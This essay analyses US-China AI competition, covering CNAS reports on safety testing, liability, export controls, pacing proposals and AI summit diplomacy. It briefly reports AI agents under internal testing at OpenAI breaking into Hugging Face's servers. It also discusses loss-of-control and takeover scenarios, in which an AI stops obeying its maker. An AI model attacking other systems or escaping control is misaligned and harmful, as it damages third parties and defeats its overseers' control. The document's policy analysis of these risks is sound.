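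In the worked example of two states, Scharre wants both to test fully. They would still be competing, each with a 50% chance of being first. But A gains 10 points by rushing even when it knows that B is testing, so proof of B's caution does not remove A's incentive to rush. Such proof helps only if the two states meet repeatedly and each can reward the other's restraint.

Information is more useful to a government that is far ahead and rushes because it wrongly believes its rival is equally advanced. But that government needs to know how much progress the rival has made, which it would not learn from finding out how carefully the rival tests.

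Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its testing office and withdrawn the office's old reports from public view, sending roughly the opposite signals to those Scharre recommended. He did not say what the United States should do if it competes without shaping the competition. His nuclear comparison would still justify competing, but his warning implies that the danger is growing.

### Testing as a source of advantage

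Scharre also argued that safety and military strength do not conflict. He complained that senior defence officials had sometimes described safety and ethics as a burden on the United States but not on its adversaries. He replied that armed forces need systems that do what their commanders intend, and that testing finds the ones that don't, so better testing would make American AI more effective as well as safer. He expected this benefit "in the long run" and accepted that more rigorous testing would be needed in the near term.

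The length of the long run depends on the system. Suppose a new drone succeeds in 60% of its missions as first built, and in 90% after six months of tests and repairs. One force fields it at once and never improves it, while another waits six months for the better version. If both fly at the same steady rate, they will have completed equal numbers of successful missions 18 months after the start, and the force that waited will be ahead from then on. A government that expects the war to end within 18 months would do better to rush.

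A force can also field the drone immediately and fix it later. It then has the 60% drone for six months and the 90% drone afterwards, which is better than waiting if nothing else matters. The Pentagon took a similar approach with the F-35. This comparison leaves out the cost of fixing aircraft already delivered and any accidents during the first six months.

The case for testing before fielding therefore rests largely on preventing harm that later repairs can't undo, such as a crash that kills Marines or a false alarm that starts a battle. This is a good safety reason to test first, but it doesn't follow from Scharre's claim that the gains in effectiveness justify testing.

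Some safety tests give a weapon's owner no military benefit. A cyber weapon, for example, might disable its target and then spread to hospitals in neutral countries. Testing for that spread would delay the weapon without making it better at disabling the target. Safety testing gives a military an advantage only when it catches faults that would hurt its own side.

In November 2025, Egan and colleagues made a similar argument about frontier AI, calling effective risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". Their reasoning depends mainly on public trust. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades, and Egan and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could do the same to American AI. In their view, a government that prevents such a disaster, or contains it quickly, protects the industry.

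They want the federal government to build three abilities: noticing new risks early, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. In practice this means:

- making CAISI the lead federal agency on AI risks;
- protecting whistleblowers at AI companies;
- preparing plans for particular emergencies in advance, and rehearsing the response with companies;
- reviewing incidents afterwards to learn from them;
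- drawing up a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing, in case voluntary arrangements fail.

Chernobyl was a Soviet accident, and if it set back nuclear power in other countries, careful testing at home can't fully protect American AI from a backlash after an accident abroad. Washington would then have a selfish reason to help China avoid accidents. Egan and colleagues partly address this by advising the government to work with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to AI incidents.

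Fear of a backlash can also encourage secrecy, because the public can only react to accidents it hears about. An official who cared only about the industry's reputation might hide a failure instead of preventing the next one. The proposals for whistleblowers and reviews discourage such secrecy, so they matter more to the argument than their place in a list of nine recommendations suggests.

Egan and colleagues also say that companies lack the commercial incentive to manage national-security risks. This seems to contradict the claim that managing risk is good for progress, since companies profit from progress, but both can be true if a disaster hurts the whole industry. Suppose a safeguard costs one company $30 million and prevents $100 million in expected losses, which the company would share equally with four others. The industry would gain $70 million, but the company would spend $30 million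 to save itself $20 million, so it leaves the safeguard out.

The attack on Hugging Face eight months later was only a mild test of the predicted backlash. State attorneys general began asking questions, and OpenAI paused some of its work for weeks. Nuclear power suffered a far greater setback that lasted decades, but the Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it does not show what would follow a deadly accident.

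### Measuring Chinese systems instead of the gap

In *Red Lines*, Remler proposes to stop treating AI competition as a race. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself, or suppress dissent on a large scale, threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. Policy based on who is ahead leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He concludes that officials should measure the absolute capabilities of Chinese systems and set goals accordingly. For example, they could ask whether a policy would keep Chinese AI from sustaining certain kinds of autonomous hacking until after 2028.

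He thinks maintaining "as large of a lead as possible" is a more useful aim than winning the race, although he says it still partly hides the problem. Chinese systems had stayed roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier for two years. When he wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. He wants CAISI to get $10 million to $20 million a year to produce one within 72 hours of every major release.

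Complacency and defeatism are different problems from the one Scharre described, in which a frightened government hurries, but Remler's argument bears on that problem too. If American progress does little to reduce the threat from Chinese hacking or surveillance, getting further ahead is worth less than officials suppose, and they have less reason to skip tests to do it. Remler does not draw this conclusion.

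He says instead that the threats call for stronger measures against China, such as tighter export controls and investment restrictions. These measures slow a rival without requiring American developers to go faster, so they put less direct pressure on American testing than a sprint would. They could still increase the pressure on Chinese developers.

Absolute measurement can also create haste. An official who learns that China will reach a dangerous capability by 2028 may rush to build a defence against it. The risk depends on the response, since better network security is less likely to cause accidents than a hurriedly built cyber weapon.

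Remler does not apply the method to his own country's companies. He writes that by concentrating on American frontier systems, the Western AI community has inflated the risks of technology "built under the rule of law" and spared Chinese developers scrutiny. One month after he published, agents from an American company broke into Hugging Face. A system that can attack other companies' servers is dangerous in absolute terms wherever its developer is based.

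Remler could reply that American companies publish more documentation and submit to outside testing, and OpenAI did let METR and Redwood examine its agents' transcripts. But these practices did not prevent the break-in, which Hugging Face was the first to notice and disclose.

His evidence also shows how hard it is to avoid relative measures. The summary of *Red Lines* supports the case for absolute measures with a relative one, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

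### Preparing for human-level AI

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program, considers the most extreme version of the competition. He asks what Washington and Beijing would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed, without predicting that it will arrive.

Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. He lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, political upheaval, and large-scale loss of control over the AI. He also thinks the race towards AGI could raise the risk of war or disaster. Because the two countries will remain rivals but also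 need some coordination, he tells officials to manage that tension instead of choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

His wording makes the middle course sound obvious, because hardly anyone favours a policy that is unmanaged or unrealistic. An official could not learn from it how much speed to give up for how much stability. That depends on how valuable it is to be first, and his own premise favours caution. In the worked example, if being first were worth 50 points instead of 100, because the winner struggled to make use of its system, a state would gain 15 points and lose 20 by rushing, so both states would test.

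Stokes also doubts that China is racing for AGI the way American companies are. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If he is right, and Washington hurries because it believes China is making an all-out effort, it is making the mistake Scharre warned about in 2019 of racing against its own perception.

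Some of his recommendations depend on the opposite premise, that AGI would be decisive. He wants the government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the options he discusses, from sabotage and cyberattack to missiles and bombs. He says the last of these would "carry the most escalation risk". A government would hardly consider a war with a nuclear power over a technology it expected to be slow and difficult to use.

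Stokes can answer that he is preparing for uncertainty about whether AGI will prove decisive, and that an exercise is not an attack. It could even convince officials that strikes would be a terrible idea. But other governments also read CNAS reports, and they might see such an exercise as a sign that the US is considering strikes.

In September 2026 Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper stressed CNAS's closeness to official Washington and warned that the ideas might become policy, though it acknowledged that Stokes had spoken of the danger of escalation. The commentary shows how preparations that an American author considers prudent can look like a threat in China, which is how a security dilemma begins. But one hostile commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's press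 doesn't show that Chinese officials or developers changed anything.

Stokes's plan to intervene also works against his recommendation that the United States track the computing power and other inputs that go into AGI and watch for key performance thresholds. Beijing would have more reason to hide its most advanced projects if it thought that crossing a threshold might bring sabotage or an air strike. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can hide their best systems, so the threat could make careful competition less likely.

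### Making companies pay for unsafe AI

Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease, who work on economics and security at CNAS, look at companies in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026). They acknowledge the conflict more openly than the other authors do. Trying to stay ahead of rivals, they write, may lead to "dangerous AI race dynamics", in which developers neglect misuse and loss of control. Pausing until those problems are solved could mean the United States loses its position, because adversaries might not accept the same limits.

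Gertz and Kilcrease start from the fact that private firms develop AI, so commercial incentives determine much of what the technology becomes. Other people bear part of the harm when a company's system fails or a criminal misuses it. Gertz and Kilcrease think rigid rules are unlikely to work while the technology changes so fast, so they propose changing the incentives instead. They want companies to disclose more, Congress to settle who is legally liable for AI accidents, insurers to cover the risk, and government to favour safe products when it buys.

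In the earlier example of five companies, the one that refused to spend $30 million on a safeguard was counting only its own $20 million share of the losses. If the law made it liable for the full $100 million, it would buy the safeguard without any official telling it which one to use. This is the only one of the five arguments that involves directly changing what a developer gains by cutting corners.

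Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its real size. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the problem arises for the events its safety rules cover. Insurance could raise the limit, but insurers find it hard to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

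Customers will not always press developers to make AI safe. Gertz and Kilcrease expect companies and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge whether a product is safe. AI that a developer uses only internally has no outside customers to apply that pressure. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore want developers to be required to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly those from internal use.

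Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report might have revealed the earlier warnings, but only if OpenAI had recognised them as serious. The staff who restarted the evaluations did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

The government is also a less cautious customer than the paper assumes. Hegseth's AI directive four months earlier had prioritised fast delivery. A company meeting this demand would deliver sooner but might not test for longer. Gertz and Kilcrease are right that government purchases send a strong signal, but in 2026 they signalled a preference for speed.

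American liability law would not reach most of what Chinese developers do. Gertz and Kilcrease would restrict Chinese firms' access to the American market where the risk justifies it, so a careless Chinese company could lose its American sales but not its sales elsewhere. They also want export controls to limit China's ability to build frontier AI. Their proposal therefore deals much better with competition between American companies than with competition between countries.

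It also offers those companies a way to stop undercutting one another. Competitors that agree to delay a product may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Gertz and Kilcrease ask the government to say when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety. A clear answer would let a company adopt a costly precaution knowing that its closest competitors had agreed to it too.

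### Race language in CNAS publications

Scharre used "arms race" in the subtitle of a 2019 essay, but in 2021 he advised states to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims could encourage others to take shortcuts. CNAS authors have not followed that advice. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* describes the contest as "echoing both the nuclear arms race and the space race" in its urgency and scope. Stokes writes of a race towards AGI. A commentary summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) urges the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers.

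Some of the inconsistency is only apparent. Drexel was comparing the stakes of two contests, which does not contradict Scharre's finding that military spending on AI did not amount to an arms race. CNAS takes no institutional position, so its authors are also free to disagree. Scharre addressed his advice to governments, whose statements have more influence abroad than a think tank's.

His reason for the advice still applies to think tanks. He worried about what listeners do when they hear that a race is on, and those listeners may miss the distinction between urgency and spending. Global Times attributed Stokes's report to CNAS as a whole, which suggests that foreign readers pay little attention to a disclaimer that authors speak for themselves.

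Nobody has measured whether such language leads officials to cut tests. Hegseth used it in ordering his department to accept more risk, but he may only have been justifying something he already wanted. There is also no evidence that he took the words from CNAS.

Avoiding the word "race" would not solve the problem if the stakes really are comparable to those of nuclear weapons, because an author who believed that and played it down would mislead readers. Scharre asked for a forthright account of the risks and noted why officials hesitate to give one. People trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy don't like to call the technology unready, and they may fear that engineers will refuse to work with the armed forces. In his view, an official who calls the competition urgent should also say that an untested system can hurt the country that fields it.

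### How the recommendations divide

Each author's recommendations show their priorities more clearly than their language does. Several recommendations serve more than one purpose, so the counts below involve some judgement.

| Work | Getting ahead of China or countering its AI | Reducing accidents, misuse or conflict | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* | 0 | 3 | 0 |
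| Egan and colleagues | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gertz and Kilcrease | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remler | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stokes | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The authors differ mainly in where they see the danger. Scharre and Egan's team worry about unreliable technology and unprepared American institutions, and they propose tests, plans and exchanges of information. Remler thinks the most significant risks come from China's political system, so he recommends examining and restricting Chinese models. Stokes has both concerns. Only one of his nine recommendations, opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, is plainly about shared risk, and he doesn't recommend that American developers test for longer.

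It is reasonable for authors to divide the subject, and Scharre himself wrote separate works on the dangers of competition and on how the United States could keep its lead. The risk is that a government will take only the advice it likes. An administration that wants speed can adopt the recommendations on countering China and postpone testing, and each report, read alone, will seem to support its choice.

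These recommendations don't specify how much of a lead the United States should give up for a given reduction in risk. Gertz and Kilcrease come closest to raising the question, but they answer that the country should pursue safety, control and strategic advantage together, "without sacrificing any one for the sake of another". That is possible when a policy serves all three, as better security for AI laboratories might. Their answer doesn't help when the goals conflict, such as when a test takes six months and a rival is four months behind.

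### Objections from outside CNAS

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that weaker AI rules do not improve national security, because leads in AI soon disappear, well-designed rules need not slow innovation, and unsafe AI harms the country that deploys it.

Most of this supports Scharre and Egan's team, who also say that safety helps a country compete, but it counts against their colleagues' reluctance to regulate. Egan and colleagues warn repeatedly about burdensome rules, and Gertz and Kilcrease prefer incentives to fixed requirements. If Abiri is right that good rules impose little burden, CNAS authors are giving up protection to avoid a burden they have not shown to be large. They could reply that they also propose compulsory measures, including disclosure of severe risks, and that a rule written for one generation of models may be useless for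 the next.

Abiri's point about short-lived leads counts against Remler's preference for the largest possible lead and Drexel's advice to widen it. Remler's figures partly answer this, because the gap has lasted for two years, staying between 3 and 12 months. But it hasn't become large despite export controls, and the two-country models are least reassuring when the leader is only modestly ahead of a capable rival.

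Superintelligence raises a different objection, because the power that would make it worth racing for would also make the race dangerous. A government would take great risks to build it first only if it expected a decisive advantage over every other military. Its rivals could see this too and would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded. The government could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or thought they could still win. But data centres on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide, and rivals who thought they could still win would be close behind, which would make rushing more tempting.

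The same reasoning applies to loss of control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it stopped obeying. In the worked example, a prize of 1,000 points with an accident loss of 100 would make rushing worthwhile at any level of risk. If the loss also rises to 1,000, a state gains by rushing only when its chance of causing an accident is below 30%, as before. A government therefore can't dismiss the danger just because the prize is large.

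This objection applies most strongly to Stokes, because he shows how it could come true. If Washington might bomb Chinese data centres to prevent a Chinese AGI, Beijing has the same reason to consider bombing American ones, as TechRadar also argues. Stokes could answer the objection by insisting that AGI would not bring dominance, but that would also remove the best reason for planning an attack.

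The objection also weakens Scharre's nuclear comparison, because a nuclear weapon does not act on its own. It has little bearing on the rest of his argument, which concerns targeting software, drones and cyber tools that are useful but not decisive. A country can fall somewhat behind on those systems while it finishes testing them and still defend itself.

Defenders of racing can answer that abstaining would leave a rival to build superintelligence alone, with the same risk of losing control of it. That answer is serious if the rival would go ahead regardless, but weaker if the rival is hurrying mainly because the United States is. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in Stokes's account, AGI is not yet China's central goal.

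## The 2026 dispute over whether the United States can slow down

CNAS authors leave open how much of its lead the United States should give up for safety. In 2026, people inside the AI companies made that question pressing by arguing that frontier AI was advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe. The dispute that followed tests two ideas behind competing carefully: that a lead gives a country room for caution, and that rivals can agree on limited measures while they go on competing.

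### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, although it did not define how pacing would work, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

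On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to do so. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

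Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or cyberattacks from models too weak to attempt them. By 2026 he thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
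2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, also said that frontier AI development needed pacing.

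### The government's objection

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the American side of AI talks with Beijing, rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause," he said at a public event, "because the Chinese won't pause." After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and said some people put it at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

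These arguments are hard to reconcile. Bessent thinks the country has no room to slow down, but if Trump is right about the lead, it has at least a year's worth. Trump treated the lead as something to protect, saying that a country in front does not "open it up". Hegseth also believed that the United States was ahead when he ordered the armed forces to hurry. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a government will use a large lead to be cautious just because it can.

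Bessent's prediction about China looked right in the short term. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut it out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Singer thinks the reaction reflects the state of relations with Washington and may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

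Amodei partly shares Bessent's view. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked Congress for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. The two men disagree about whether a partial slowdown would also let China overtake the United States. The answer depends on the size of the American lead and how much China's progress relies on American work.

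### ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, built an estimate from two existing pieces of research. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

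IFP attributed about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because Chinese developers can also gain by copying proven techniques, buying older training data cheaply, or stealing secrets. The newsletter concludes that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

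One way to slow down is to limit the computing power that companies use to develop new models. IFP's figures imply that each doubling of computing power adds roughly three months or a little more to the lead, since a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. An American company that halved its computing power for research would lose about that much. ChinaTalk likewise expects such limits to use up much of the lead but not all of it.

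The other way is for companies to keep building models but test them longer before release. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This option gives up the least of the American lead, but it does little about the danger that worried Amodei. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the July attack. ChinaTalk says that delaying releases isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

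The United States would find it harder to take Amodei's "extra year or two" without losing its lead. If American developers took a year longer to reach a dangerous level of capability and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would get there five or six months earlier. If Chinese developers instead lost all the benefit of following, they would arrive a month or two after the Americans. The result would probably fall between these, because they would keep what they had already learned. A two-year delay would put China ahead in either case unless it slowed down too.

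ChinaTalk's figures could be wrong in several places. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so the newsletter's author thinks the true American lead is about two months longer. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China will lose much of the benefit of following, even without a slowdown. The underlying American lead would then grow, but delaying releases would do less to protect it.

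The estimate also depends on which computing ratio is the right one, as a second analysis shows.

### Forethought's argument from computing power

In October, Avi Parrack wrote *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) for the research organisation Forethought. He took the safety case for slowing down as given and considered only national security. He argued that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's and would take China years to match, and that a research lead of a few months matters less.

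He derived two results from that ratio, the first about research speed. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. The gain is smaller than the ratio because researchers cannot run everything in parallel. An American company could therefore match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

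The other result is that the United States would have more computing power left to run AI. If China has one unit of computing power to the United States' nine and puts half a unit into research, it has half a unit left to run AI for its economy and armed forces. The United States could match that research and have 8.5 units left, 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, 7.5 units would remain, 15 times as much.

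| Source | Estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | China is 6–7 months behind | Release dates reflecting real progress |
| ChinaTalk | 13–14 months behind without American work to follow | A sixteenfold computing advantage, and past growth continuing |
| Parrack | Nine times China's AI computing power | China not getting many more chips |
| Parrack | Research 1.9 times as fast at a leading company | Both sides having equally capable AI |
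| Trump | 12 to 24 months ahead | He gave no method |

The difference between 16 and 3.5 matters a great deal, though the two figures may not measure the same things. Applying IFP's reasoning to a ratio of 3.5 gives a lead of about six months from computing power alone, instead of 13. Chinese models already trail by roughly that much, so following American work would explain little of their progress, and a slower American frontier would hardly slow them down. The argument that the United States can slow down without giving up its lead is therefore much weaker if individual companies compete with each other than if each country can pool its computing power.

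Parrack also assumes that a larger supply of AI makes up for not having the best systems. That is plausible for routine work and for defending many networks at once. It is less plausible if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because the first country to reach that point could soon have much better systems. Scharre's view that the Pentagon is 5 to 10 years behind the frontier is another difficulty, since a large supply of AI gives the armed forces little if they do not use it.

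Parrack's most hopeful claim is that pacing may not cause any delay. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier company might avoid these. But his evidence comes from one company, and going slowly does not by itself prevent mistakes. His point about spying is stronger. Any lead could disappear overnight if China stole an American model, and the companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. Slower frontier development would give them time to improve their security.

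### Whether export controls make caution affordable

Supporters of export controls usually say the controls protect American power, but they also have a safety argument, which Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out in May. It argued that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thought stricter controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also expected safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

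Four months later, Amodei wanted a delay of about the same size as that target, but the measured lead is about half the lower figure. His plan therefore needs either tighter controls or Chinese cooperation. Tighter controls would also help Anthropic commercially by weakening its Chinese competitors.

CNAS authors make part of this argument. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie call controls on chips and chipmaking equipment vital to maintaining and extending the American lead, according to a September 2026 digest from CNAS. Egan and James Sanders objected that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China threatened an important advantage. In the digest's summaries, these pieces defend the lead as a source of strength, not as time for testing. Gertz and Kilcrease, who also want controls, warned that a pause could lead the United States to lose its position. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider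 is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, but the newsletter's estimate is not CNAS work.

Controls cannot fix one weakness in the safety argument, which is that a national lead over China does not give any one American company a lead over the others. American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. A company that spends three months on extra tests may stay ahead of Chinese developers but lose customers to an American rival. Amodei's second step addresses this problem, but Leicht thinks almost as much risk would remain if one major developer refused to join. He adds that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

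Opponents say controls make the rivalry worse. Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how, from 2022, American officials combined an effort to build human-level AI first with an effort to slow China down. Beijing could see a proposal to slow AI development while keeping the controls as a request to accept second place.

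Anthropic responds to the point about self-sufficiency by noting that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This is good evidence that the controls work as intended so far, but it does not address the complaint that they make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

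McGuire argues the opposite in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and thinks only narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on export controls can change its calculations. Events in 2026 do not settle the disagreement. Trump loosened the controls by allowing H200 sales, and Beijing still dismissed pacing. Beijing also agreed to AI talks while most of the controls were in force.

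### What Stokes and Remler proposed

CNAS authors have been more specific about agreements than about pacing. In November 2025, three of them argued in Breaking Defense that setting global standards for military AI also means working with Beijing (*To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*). Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler made a fuller case for talks in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, which CNAS published on 4 May 2026, before Trump's visit to China.

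Stokes and Remler wanted Trump to raise nuclear weapons first. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use them. Trump could reaffirm this, have experts work out what it means in practice, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Stokes and Remler asked what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. Officials who had discussed such cases would find it easier to tell an accident from an attack.

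They expected two objections. The first was that talks lead to concessions, and they replied that diplomats can also deliver threats and so strengthen deterrence. The second was that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They replied that the United States already has principles for military AI, supported by 54 other countries, so its diplomats could promote those principles without giving up capabilities.

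Stokes and Remler acknowledge that their proposal is modest. "At best", they write, talks could keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop a spiral into conflict. The proposal addresses the last step in Scharre's chain of events, when an accident escalates. It would not lengthen any test, and they assure readers that it would not put unrealistic constraints on military innovation. By making accidents less dangerous, it could make rushing slightly more attractive, much as safety research can in the two-country models. That drawback is small compared with the benefit of avoiding a war over a drone collision.

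In a CNAS commentary, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan also cautioned against bringing AI into nuclear weapons operations "too quickly". He noted that it is easier to give an AI agent a goal than to specify everything else it must respect. His warning concerns one dangerous use of AI, and a government could follow his advice without slowing frontier development.

### What the summits produced

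| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First government talks on AI; the channel lapsed when the US administration changed |
| Late 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in South Korea | China raised AI as an area for cooperation; no follow-up |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
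| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for AI incidents, and another round of talks due by November |

After the May summit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal AI dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Washington did not issue a matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

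Both governments announced the September agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's description of a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives nearly the same account but uses the word "artificial". The next round appeared to be leading to a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen in November.

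Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an Arabic-language report, pointed out that the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or what kind of incident would call for its use. Before the summit, Bessent had said that officials were discussing out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Such incidents can be hard to report quickly. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack, and if the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing to report during that week.

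Trump had lowered expectations for the talks by writing that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Earlier that month the Center for American Progress had suggested five results for the talks. The governments delivered two, an emergency channel and a date for more talks, but their announcements did not include a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a promise to publish research on controlling AI, or a presidential statement on loss of control.

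Stokes and Remler's military agenda made some progress in another way. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Its one-page statement gave few details, and CBS News does not link the memorandum to AI weapons.

The Asia Society had predicted that agreement between leaders would produce "a channel, not a process". It blames the structure of both governments as much as the mistrust between them. The officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with authority. CAISI, for example, has the expertise but cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Geneva talks had relied on general diplomats and did not continue under the next president. A channel without a permanent technical staff could fail in the same way.

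### Working on safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a form of cooperation that needs no binding deal. Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two would meet to share warnings and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

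Some methods for finding a dangerous ability also help build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He also expects talks to correct false beliefs, because he thinks that leaders in each country, without information, will assume the other has given up on safety. Americans can't just believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but in a long conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about it.

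Such talks, like the openness about testing that Scharre recommended, help most where fear of the rival is exaggerated. Sheehan also opposes trading looser export controls for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks promises made reluctantly would not lead to real safety work. His position protects the American lead but denies Beijing what it most wants from the talks.

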